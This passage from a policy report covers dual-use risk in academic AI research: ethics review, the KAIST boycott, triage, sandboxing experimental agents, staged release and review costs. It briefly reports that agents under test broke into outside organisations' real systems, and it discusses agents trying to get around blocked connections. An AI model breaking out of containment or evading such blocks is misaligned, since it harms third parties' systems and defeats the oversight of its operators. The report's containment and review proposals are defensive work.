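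Committees also burden researchers whose work is harmless. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a 2011 study in which American researchers found ethics review inefficient and inconsistent, especially for projects at several sites. In some documented cases, researchers abandoned projects because of the delays. An interviewee in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* said the time needed for review affected what kind of research a project could do.

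The burden would be much heavier if every AI project needed full review. The institute reports that the number of AI papers on one open repository grew from 5,487 in 2015 to 34,376 in 2020. With two readers for each, as at Stanford, the 2020 papers alone would have needed nearly 69,000 readings. Most of that effort would have gone into work that could not seriously hurt anyone. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025), which reports on a survey of researchers who study how computers produce text, says it is fine if some people do not focus on ethics, as long as they keep up with good practice.

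#### Academic freedom

The objection from academic freedom concerns researchers' independence as well as delay. Universities are useful to society partly because their researchers can reach conclusions that governments and companies dislike. Chesterman and Loy describe academic authority as the capacity to produce and judge knowledge independently of political or commercial power. If a committee can stop a lawful project because of its possible consequences, powerful people have a new way to stop research that embarrasses them.

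Suppose a group discovers that a company's safety filter is easy to defeat. The company could argue that the finding would help criminals and ask the university to block the paper. A cautious committee might agree, since it would share the blame for an attack but get no credit for a successful publication. The public would then go on trusting a filter that doesn't work. The same could happen to research on surveillance or political persuasion. Predictions about the effects of research are often little more than guesses, so a committee could easily justify a refusal that it made for other reasons.

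This is a serious objection to a broad veto, but a much weaker one to other ways of changing a culture. Chesterman and Loy list peer review, transparency and organised scepticism, along with professional autonomy, among the practices that support academic authority. Academics already expect colleagues to question their methods, and a question about misuse at a lab meeting does not take away anyone's freedom. Even a binding rule can be fairly safe if it covers only a narrow danger, comes with reasons and allows an appeal. For the hypothetical safety filter, the group could tell the company first and publish after a fixed period, which would give the company time to repair the filter without letting it suppress the result.

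#### The companies

Another defence is that critics should focus on companies instead of universities. Chesterman and Loy argue that the centre of AI research has moved decisively to private laboratories, which have the data, computing power and engineers. Even a perfect ethical culture in every computer science department would not make a company delay a product. Universities may be more useful as independent critics, and heavy internal review could leave them less time for that role.

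The defenders are right that companies probably pose the greatest dangers, and laws should reflect this. But researchers can still carry habits they learned at a university into companies. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study which found that a quarter of the AI researchers at five leading institutions went into industry. A company with different incentives may soon change those habits.

### The KAIST boycott

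AI researchers have sometimes enforced a norm without a committee or a law. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues note in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers can influence AI through their work, their advocacy and their choice of employer. In 2018 some researchers tried refusing to work with a university.

In February that year KAIST, a leading South Korean university of science and technology, opened a centre for AI and national defence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries signed an open letter organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

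KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, quickly replied that the university had no intention of developing such weapons, and Walsh and his colleagues called off the boycott within days. They had obtained a public commitment from a major university in less time than most ethics committees take to review a project.

The boycott succeeded under unusually good conditions. The signatories had a single, named target that cared about its international reputation. Their demand was clear, and many people outside AI also find weapons that kill without human control repugnant. They sacrificed little by joining, since most could easily do without KAIST for a while. The biologists who stopped working on mirror life gave up their own projects, which is harder to ask of researchers.

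KAIST also gave up little by agreeing. It kept the centre and its partnership with Hanwha, and said that it had never planned to do what the signatories feared. If that was true, the boycott produced a useful promise but did not stop a project. The signatories could not inspect the centre's later work, so they could verify only that KAIST had made the promise.

Peer pressure could work in similar cases, for instance if a university openly announced a project most of the field considers unacceptable. The Linux maintainers had some success with it when they refused contributions from the University of Minnesota. In both cases, the people applying the pressure had something the university wanted.

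A boycott would work less well against a student who releases a hacking model. Other researchers may not hear about the project until the weights are online, and many would defend the release as useful to security. Boycotting the whole university would also punish historians and biologists who had nothing to do with the release. Colleagues could refuse to work with the student's supervisor, but they would need to agree beforehand on what kind of release deserves that response.

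### How well supported each explanation is

Evidence that a condition exists does not show that it makes researchers less careful. The ratings below depend on both.

| Explanation | Rating | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Careers reward speed and performance | Well supported | Interviews and studies of papers agree on the pressure, though nobody has measured its effect on dangerous projects |
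| Harms seem remote to people who build components | Well supported | Researchers and engineers describe their responsibility this way in separate interview studies |
| Committees lack expertise | Plausible | The shortage is well documented, but many AI projects never reach a committee |
| Openness is a norm with few exceptions | Plausible | Researchers often release risky work, but may have other reasons for doing so |
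| Industry money makes researchers less careful | Untested | The financial ties are well documented, but their effect on how researchers handle misuse is not |
| Computer scientists have no licence to lose | Untested | University biologists and chemists generally have none either, and no study has isolated the effect |

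## What an academic AI group would do in practice

A research group can decide how its own projects begin, run and end, even though it cannot change what conferences reward or who pays for AI research. A typical group has a professor, a few postdocs and several doctoral students. Most of its work is harmless, so it needs a procedure that takes little time for most projects and much more for the few that could seriously hurt someone. Seven practices would cover a project from first plan to release.

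| Practice | Who acts | What they write down |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The project's lead and a colleague from another project | Yes-or-no answers on one page, with a reason for each |
| Full review | A technical specialist and someone from another field, neither of them on the project | An opinion, with any conditions |
| Stopping conditions | The project team, with the reviewers' agreement | The events that halt the work, and who can restart it |
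| Limits on agents | The person who runs the group's computers | What the agent can reach, and the result of a test of the barriers |
| Near-miss reports | Anyone in the group | What happened, what prevented harm and what the group changed |
| Staged release | The project team and the reviewers | What goes to whom and when, and what would delay the next stage |
| A way to object or leave | The department's head of graduate studies | The student's right to another project, another supervisor and continued funding |

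There is little evidence that most of these practices prevent harm, even in biology. Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, rates the support for each part of a proposed biosecurity programme. Several authoritative bodies recommend screening by institutions, but the case for safeguards on communicating dangerous results rests mainly on Zhang's own reading of related evidence. An AI group would therefore be relying on sensible proposals and on lessons from other people's accidents.

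### Triage before work begins

Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that AI is so difficult to govern that researchers need measures that take effect early in a project. The measures include checklists and pre-registration, in which researchers record their questions and methods before they start. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on dual use in language technology, also suggests using pre-registration to consider misuse at the proposal stage. A group that already writes a plan for each project could simply add a page to it. The page might ask:

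- Could the result help someone do serious harm that they could not easily do now?
- Will the system act on computers, accounts or people outside the group?
- Does the project remove or weaken a safeguard?
- Does the group plan to release anything dangerous that it could not take back?

A single "yes" or "not sure" would send the project to full review. In *Pushing the Limits*, Gold and Purves (2026) propose simple screening questions for reviewing computing's environmental impact. The answers are used only to decide whether a project needs review, and the justification comes later, because a researcher who had to weigh harms against benefits on the triage form could too easily talk herself out of a review.

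But Gold and Purves's own questions would not work well as triage for an AI group. Gold and Purves ask whether a project uses cloud computing, specialist hardware such as graphics processors, unusually demanding algorithms, or services that depend on any of these, such as large language models, so nearly every AI project would need review. The questions would be more useful across a whole university, where most research uses ordinary computers. An AI group could instead ask every project for a short estimate of its computing needs and leave a closer look to the full review.

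The concern raised at the Oxford workshop about treating all AI work as high-risk applies here too. Kerasidou and colleagues give the example of a new AI-based diagnostic tool, which might need full review, and a project that uses a model to turn its findings into art, which might not. The workshop recommended identifying which types of AI research are high-risk and revising the criteria periodically as the field changes.

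Safety research should go through triage too. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, advice for people taking a biosecurity course, gives the example of a benchmark that tests whether AI models can help with dangerous biology. Developers could use it to find and fix a problem, but malicious users could run the same code to find the model that would help them most.

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) considers a stricter test, under which a technology counts as dual-use only if it has a "demonstrable potential for large-scale harm" through malevolent or negligent use. This test is too strict for triage, because the group hasn't built anything yet and can't demonstrate much about its potential for harm. Reviewers could use it later, when they have something to examine.

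### Full review by people outside the project

A flagged project goes to two reviewers. One, who could come from another computing group, should understand the method well enough to see what else it could do. The other should bring knowledge that the project lacks, such as expertise in computer crime law or an understanding of the people the system might affect. *Between academic standards and wild innovation* (Brenneis, Gehring and Lamadé) argues that AI projects need this kind of interdisciplinary assessment, and that medical ethics committees are not well prepared for it.

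A small university's ethics committee may lack the expertise to review a project. HPI's *Ethics and dual use*, guidance from a computing institute in Potsdam, says that researchers in this position must get approval from the nearest institution that has the expertise. Medical researchers at the University of Potsdam, for instance, go to the Charité hospital in Berlin. But the guidance leaves researchers to decide whether they need approval at all, which is a good reason to involve a colleague from another project in triage.

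Reviewers also need time and information. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) warns that volunteer reviewers with too many studies to read may just tick boxes. WHO wants researchers to share their own test results with reviewers, including negative and inconclusive ones. An AI group would share its model's error rates, known security weaknesses and a description of the training data. The Minnesota researchers had told their board too little about the Linux patches for the board to judge the patches properly.

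The professor should agree in advance that a flagged project will not start until the team has met the reviewers' conditions. Otherwise, the group could ignore the reviewers, as the Zurich researchers ignored their committee. The head of department can settle disputes.

Full review is also a good time to consider environmental cost. Gold and Purves found research ethics policies for 22 of the 24 leading UK universities they examined, and 13 mentioned the environment. Those policies typically did not specify what counted as environmental harm, so Gold and Purves wrote seven criteria for reviewers. Under these, researchers should:

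- minimise the data they use;
- show that they need the technology at all;
- justify how long they will store data;
- use no more computing than the question requires;
- account for the outside services they rely on;
- estimate the carbon cost;
- reuse existing hardware where they can.

Asking whether the technology is necessary may be the most useful of these questions for an AI group, since a student may have chosen the largest model out of habit. Gold and Purves have not yet piloted their scheme, so it is unclear how much time it would take or how many designs it would change.

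A further difficulty for English universities is that guidance from the Office for Students, the sector's regulator, suggests that ethics committees should not impose requirements about research quality or the university's reputation. Gold and Purves doubt that anyone can cleanly separate quality from ethics, because a badly designed study wastes resources, and they fear reviewers will become too timid. Reviewers could avoid some of these problems by tying each condition to a specific harm. For example, "use a smaller model because it will answer the question with less energy" is easier to defend than "use a better method".

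### Written conditions for stopping

Deciding beforehand what would make the group stop a project is much easier than stopping it after a year's work. The team should therefore write down its conditions before it begins, in terms that an outsider could check. For example, two people could agree on whether the team has met the condition "Stop if the model completes any of these ten attacks without human help", but "Stop if the model becomes dangerous" is too vague.

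Anyone in the group, including the newest student, should be able to halt the work, but only the reviewers should be able to let it resume. The US pathogen policy of 2026 also requires researchers to stop at once if they find an unexpected danger.

The team won't foresee every danger, and WHO notes that ethics committees often lack the resources to check on a project once it is under way. At Oxford, workshop participants noted that the best technique for a study might change even between approval and the start of work. They recommended trying a "rolling review" of projects that researchers expect to change significantly. Kerasidou and colleagues report that Oxford is monitoring applications to see whether this would help. It is unclear whether the university's existing system of amendments and annual reports would be enough.

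A small group can simply repeat the triage whenever a project gets a new model, new data or wider access. Each repeat takes an hour, and it would have caught the Zurich researchers' switch to profiling individual users.

### Limits on what experimental agents can reach

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code or using a web browser, to reach a goal. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' real systems. Both companies have more security staff than any university group, so a group should not assume that its setup will keep an agent inside the experiment.

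*Defense in depth for your research (project)*, an online guide for researchers, recommends applying the security principle of least privilege to AI agents, which means giving an agent access only to what its task requires and never unrestricted access to personal or confidential data. To do this, the person who runs the group's computers would put the agent on a separate machine that holds no passwords for university systems. A second machine, which the agent cannot alter, would limit the agent's connections to listed addresses and keep a log.

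Someone should test these barriers before the agent runs. A short script can try to reach forbidden addresses by several routes, and the group can fix whatever lets it through. WHO similarly recommends "red teaming" (deliberately looking for a system's failures) before research with human participants, but warns that it does not solve every problem. A script tries only the routes its author thought of, and a capable agent may find others, so someone still has to watch the log.

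Such precautions would be excessive for a model that sorts photographs. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a statement by the European Commission's science and ethics advisers, supports letting lower-risk applications progress faster but calls for stronger testing and human oversight for AI that is highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The advisers were writing about deployment in general, but an experiment on the live internet is close to deployment because the agent acts on systems that strangers use.

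### Reporting near misses

In a group that takes near misses seriously, whoever notices one writes a few lines about what happened, and the group discusses them at its next meeting. They do this even though nobody was hurt and the easiest thing would be to say nothing. For example, an agent might try and fail to get around a blocked connection, or a student might leave dangerous weights in a public folder for ten minutes before noticing. The professor should report their own mistakes too, because students will otherwise suspect that reports count against the people who make them.

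At Texas Tech, some chemistry students heard of an earlier near miss only after the 2010 explosion. For AI in general, Ethics Advice Mechanism recommends reporting incidents and learning from near misses.

One group will see too few near misses to learn much from its own, so it should send its department reports of them with names removed, leaving out the details of any security flaw that the owner has not yet fixed. WHO also suggests that funders require researchers to report their successes and difficulties with ethical risks at the end of a project. These reports could help funders write better rules, but they may arrive two years too late to help a neighboring group.

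### Staged release

For a hazardous model, the team and its reviewers agree on a release plan before the paper is ready. The group might first publish its findings without the weights. It could then let other researchers send test inputs to a copy of the model on its own machines, so they could check the results without getting the weights. Vetted security researchers might get the weights some months later. Releasing the weights to the public would need a new decision, and might never happen.

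A staged release is easier to justify when the plan says what the group hopes to learn at each stage. If testers find that the model adds almost nothing to existing tools, the group can release it sooner. If they find a new danger, it can wait or stop. A delay with no such purpose mostly postpones the problem, and others may soon build on what the group has already published. WHO notes that a commercial product can follow AI research in as little as 12 months.

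Staged release hinders science, because outsiders who can only send a model test inputs cannot study its internal workings. Vetting can also favour well-connected researchers over equally careful people at less famous universities. The group should therefore restrict only the dangerous part. It can often publish its evaluation method and most of its code while holding back the weights.

### A way for students to object or leave

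A doctoral student who thinks a project is dangerous may be afraid to complain about a supervisor who controls their funding and references. *Safe Science* recognised this problem in chemistry. An open-door policy does little to help, because the student would have to take the complaint to that same supervisor.

The department could settle the terms for objecting to a project or leaving it when the student arrives. The student would have a named second supervisor outside the group and could raise an objection with the head of graduate studies. If the student left the project, the department would guarantee enough funding to start another, perhaps six months' worth. The student would keep authorship credit for completed work, and the second supervisor could write the student's reference.

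Support for this arrangement is indirect. WHO wants researchers who face ethical problems to have the resources to deal with them and the "full backing" of their institutions, but it does not describe a way for them to leave a project. Some students might use the arrangement to escape a dull topic or a bad supervisor, but that seems tolerable because a department has other reasons to help those students.

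### An agent on the live internet

Reviewers can often change a project without stopping it. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) discuss methods for considering dual-use risks when designing a technology, and reviewers can ask researchers to do the same when designing an experiment.

A hypothetical doctoral student wants to know how reliably an autonomous agent can do errands online, such as comparing prices, booking appointments and asking businesses for information. She plans to give the agent a browser, an email account and a payment card, leave it to do 1,000 errands on the live internet, and read the logs in the morning.

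At triage she answers "yes" to the question about acting outside the group, so the project goes to full review. The reviewers ask about each thing the agent could affect.

| Reviewers' question | First plan | Changed design |
|---|---|---|
| Whose systems will the agent use? | Any website it chooses | Copies of 30 websites on the group's own network, then five live sites whose owners have agreed |
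| Whom can it contact? | Any business with an email address | Mailboxes that the group controls |
| What can it buy or sign? | Anything up to the card's limit | Nothing real; the copied shops accept only test payments |
| What will it record about people? | Every page it opens | Its own actions, with personal details removed |
| Who is watching? | Nobody until morning | The student, during every run on a live site |
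| How many errands does the question need? | 1,000, chosen as a round number | A pilot of 100, then the number that the statistics require |

The copied sites let the student measure most of what she wanted to know. They also make the study easier to repeat, because a live website may look different next week. She loses some realism, since the copies won't change unexpectedly or require the agent to prove it is human. The five live sites restore some of that realism, and their owners know what to expect.

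The student and the reviewers then write the stopping condition. Their first draft would halt the experiment whenever the agent requested an address that was not on the list. This would happen constantly, because ordinary web pages are full of links and advertisements from elsewhere. The final version reads:

> All runs stop if the agent connects to an unlisted address, tries another route after the barrier blocks it, or uses a password the group did not give it. The student or the system administrator cuts the connection, saves the logs and tells the reviewers the same day. Only the reviewers can allow the runs to resume.

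The group therefore logs a blocked advertisement and continues, but ends the experiment if there is an attempt to get around the block. The student's thesis should not depend on the live runs, because she would then have a strong reason to explain away a warning sign. If the first stage alone can support a chapter, she can stop the experiment without endangering her thesis.

### What the review would cost

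To estimate roughly how much time this takes, assume a group of 12 people who each work 1,700 hours a year, or 20,400 hours in total. They start 20 projects a year, of which two are hazardous. Triage takes one person-hour per project, catches 80% of the hazardous projects and wrongly flags 15% of the other 18. A full review takes 15 person-hours.

Triage then takes 20 hours. In an average year, it sends 1.6 hazardous and 2.7 harmless projects to full review, and these 4.3 reviews take 64.5 hours. The total is about 85 hours a year, or 0.4% of the group's working time. Triage misses one hazardous project every two and a half years on average.

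The assumption that triage catches 80% of hazardous projects is probably the least certain, since the two NeurIPS committees that read the same papers mostly disagreed about which ones to flag for ethics review. The second column below shows the results if triage catches only half and the other assumptions stay the same.

| Result per year | Triage catches 80% | Triage catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
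| Full reviews | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Total hours | 84.5 | 75.5 |
| Share of working time | 0.41% | 0.37% |
| Hazardous projects missed | 0.4 | 1 |

The worse triage procedure saves nine hours a year because it sends fewer projects to review, but it misses one hazardous project a year. A department that judged triage by hours alone would choose the worse procedure.

The group could also skip triage and fully review all 20 projects. That would take 300 hours, or 1.5% of its time, which one group could manage. Finding enough reviewers would be difficult, though, because ten such groups would need 3,000 hours of review a year, nearly two people's full working time. Triaging first would reduce that to 645 hours.

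These figures include only triage and review time. Building 30 copies of websites might take the student a month, about twice as long as the group spends on triage and review in a year. The estimate also assumes that full reviewers recognise every hazardous project they see. A group wary of bureaucracy could fairly object to the month of extra work on a risky project, but it would struggle to justify objecting to one hour on an ordinary one.

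### What the group needs from others

Most of the help would have to come from the department. Someone in another group has to do the full reviews, and they will soon stop if they get no credit for it. The department should treat reviewing as part of a person's workload, as it does teaching, and count it in promotion decisions. It also has to guarantee the second supervisor and the funding for students who leave a project, because students can't rely on a professor to protect them from that same professor.

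Funders could pay for the slowest parts of the work, such as a few months spent building a test environment. They could also let a group change its goals if it meets a stopping condition, so that it doesn't have to choose between continuing a dangerous experiment and failing to deliver what it promised. WHO suggests that funders write ethical requirements into their grant agreements, pay for research teams with a wider range of expertise, and make proof of training in AI research ethics a condition of funding. Training would help people recognise a problem, but experience in biology and chemistry suggests that it won't do much unless someone also asks about the problem later.

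A university can help research groups learn from each other's mistakes instead of repeating them. Oxford's planned specialist panel could advise on cases that no single department understands, and its register of AI studies could show which problems recur. A university could collect near-miss reports in the same place. It also needs someone who can disconnect an experiment at night and a lawyer who can tell a student whether a test is legal before she runs it.

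Even a well-supported group may lose credit for its work if it spends six months on a staged release and another group publishes a similar model in the meantime. Conferences could reduce this risk by accepting papers without requiring the release of dangerous weights, provided reviewers can check the results another way. Groups that work on the same hazardous problem could also agree on a common release date. That would be worth trying in a small field such as autonomous hacking, where a few groups may know of each other's work, but the agreement would not bind a company or an outsider working alone.
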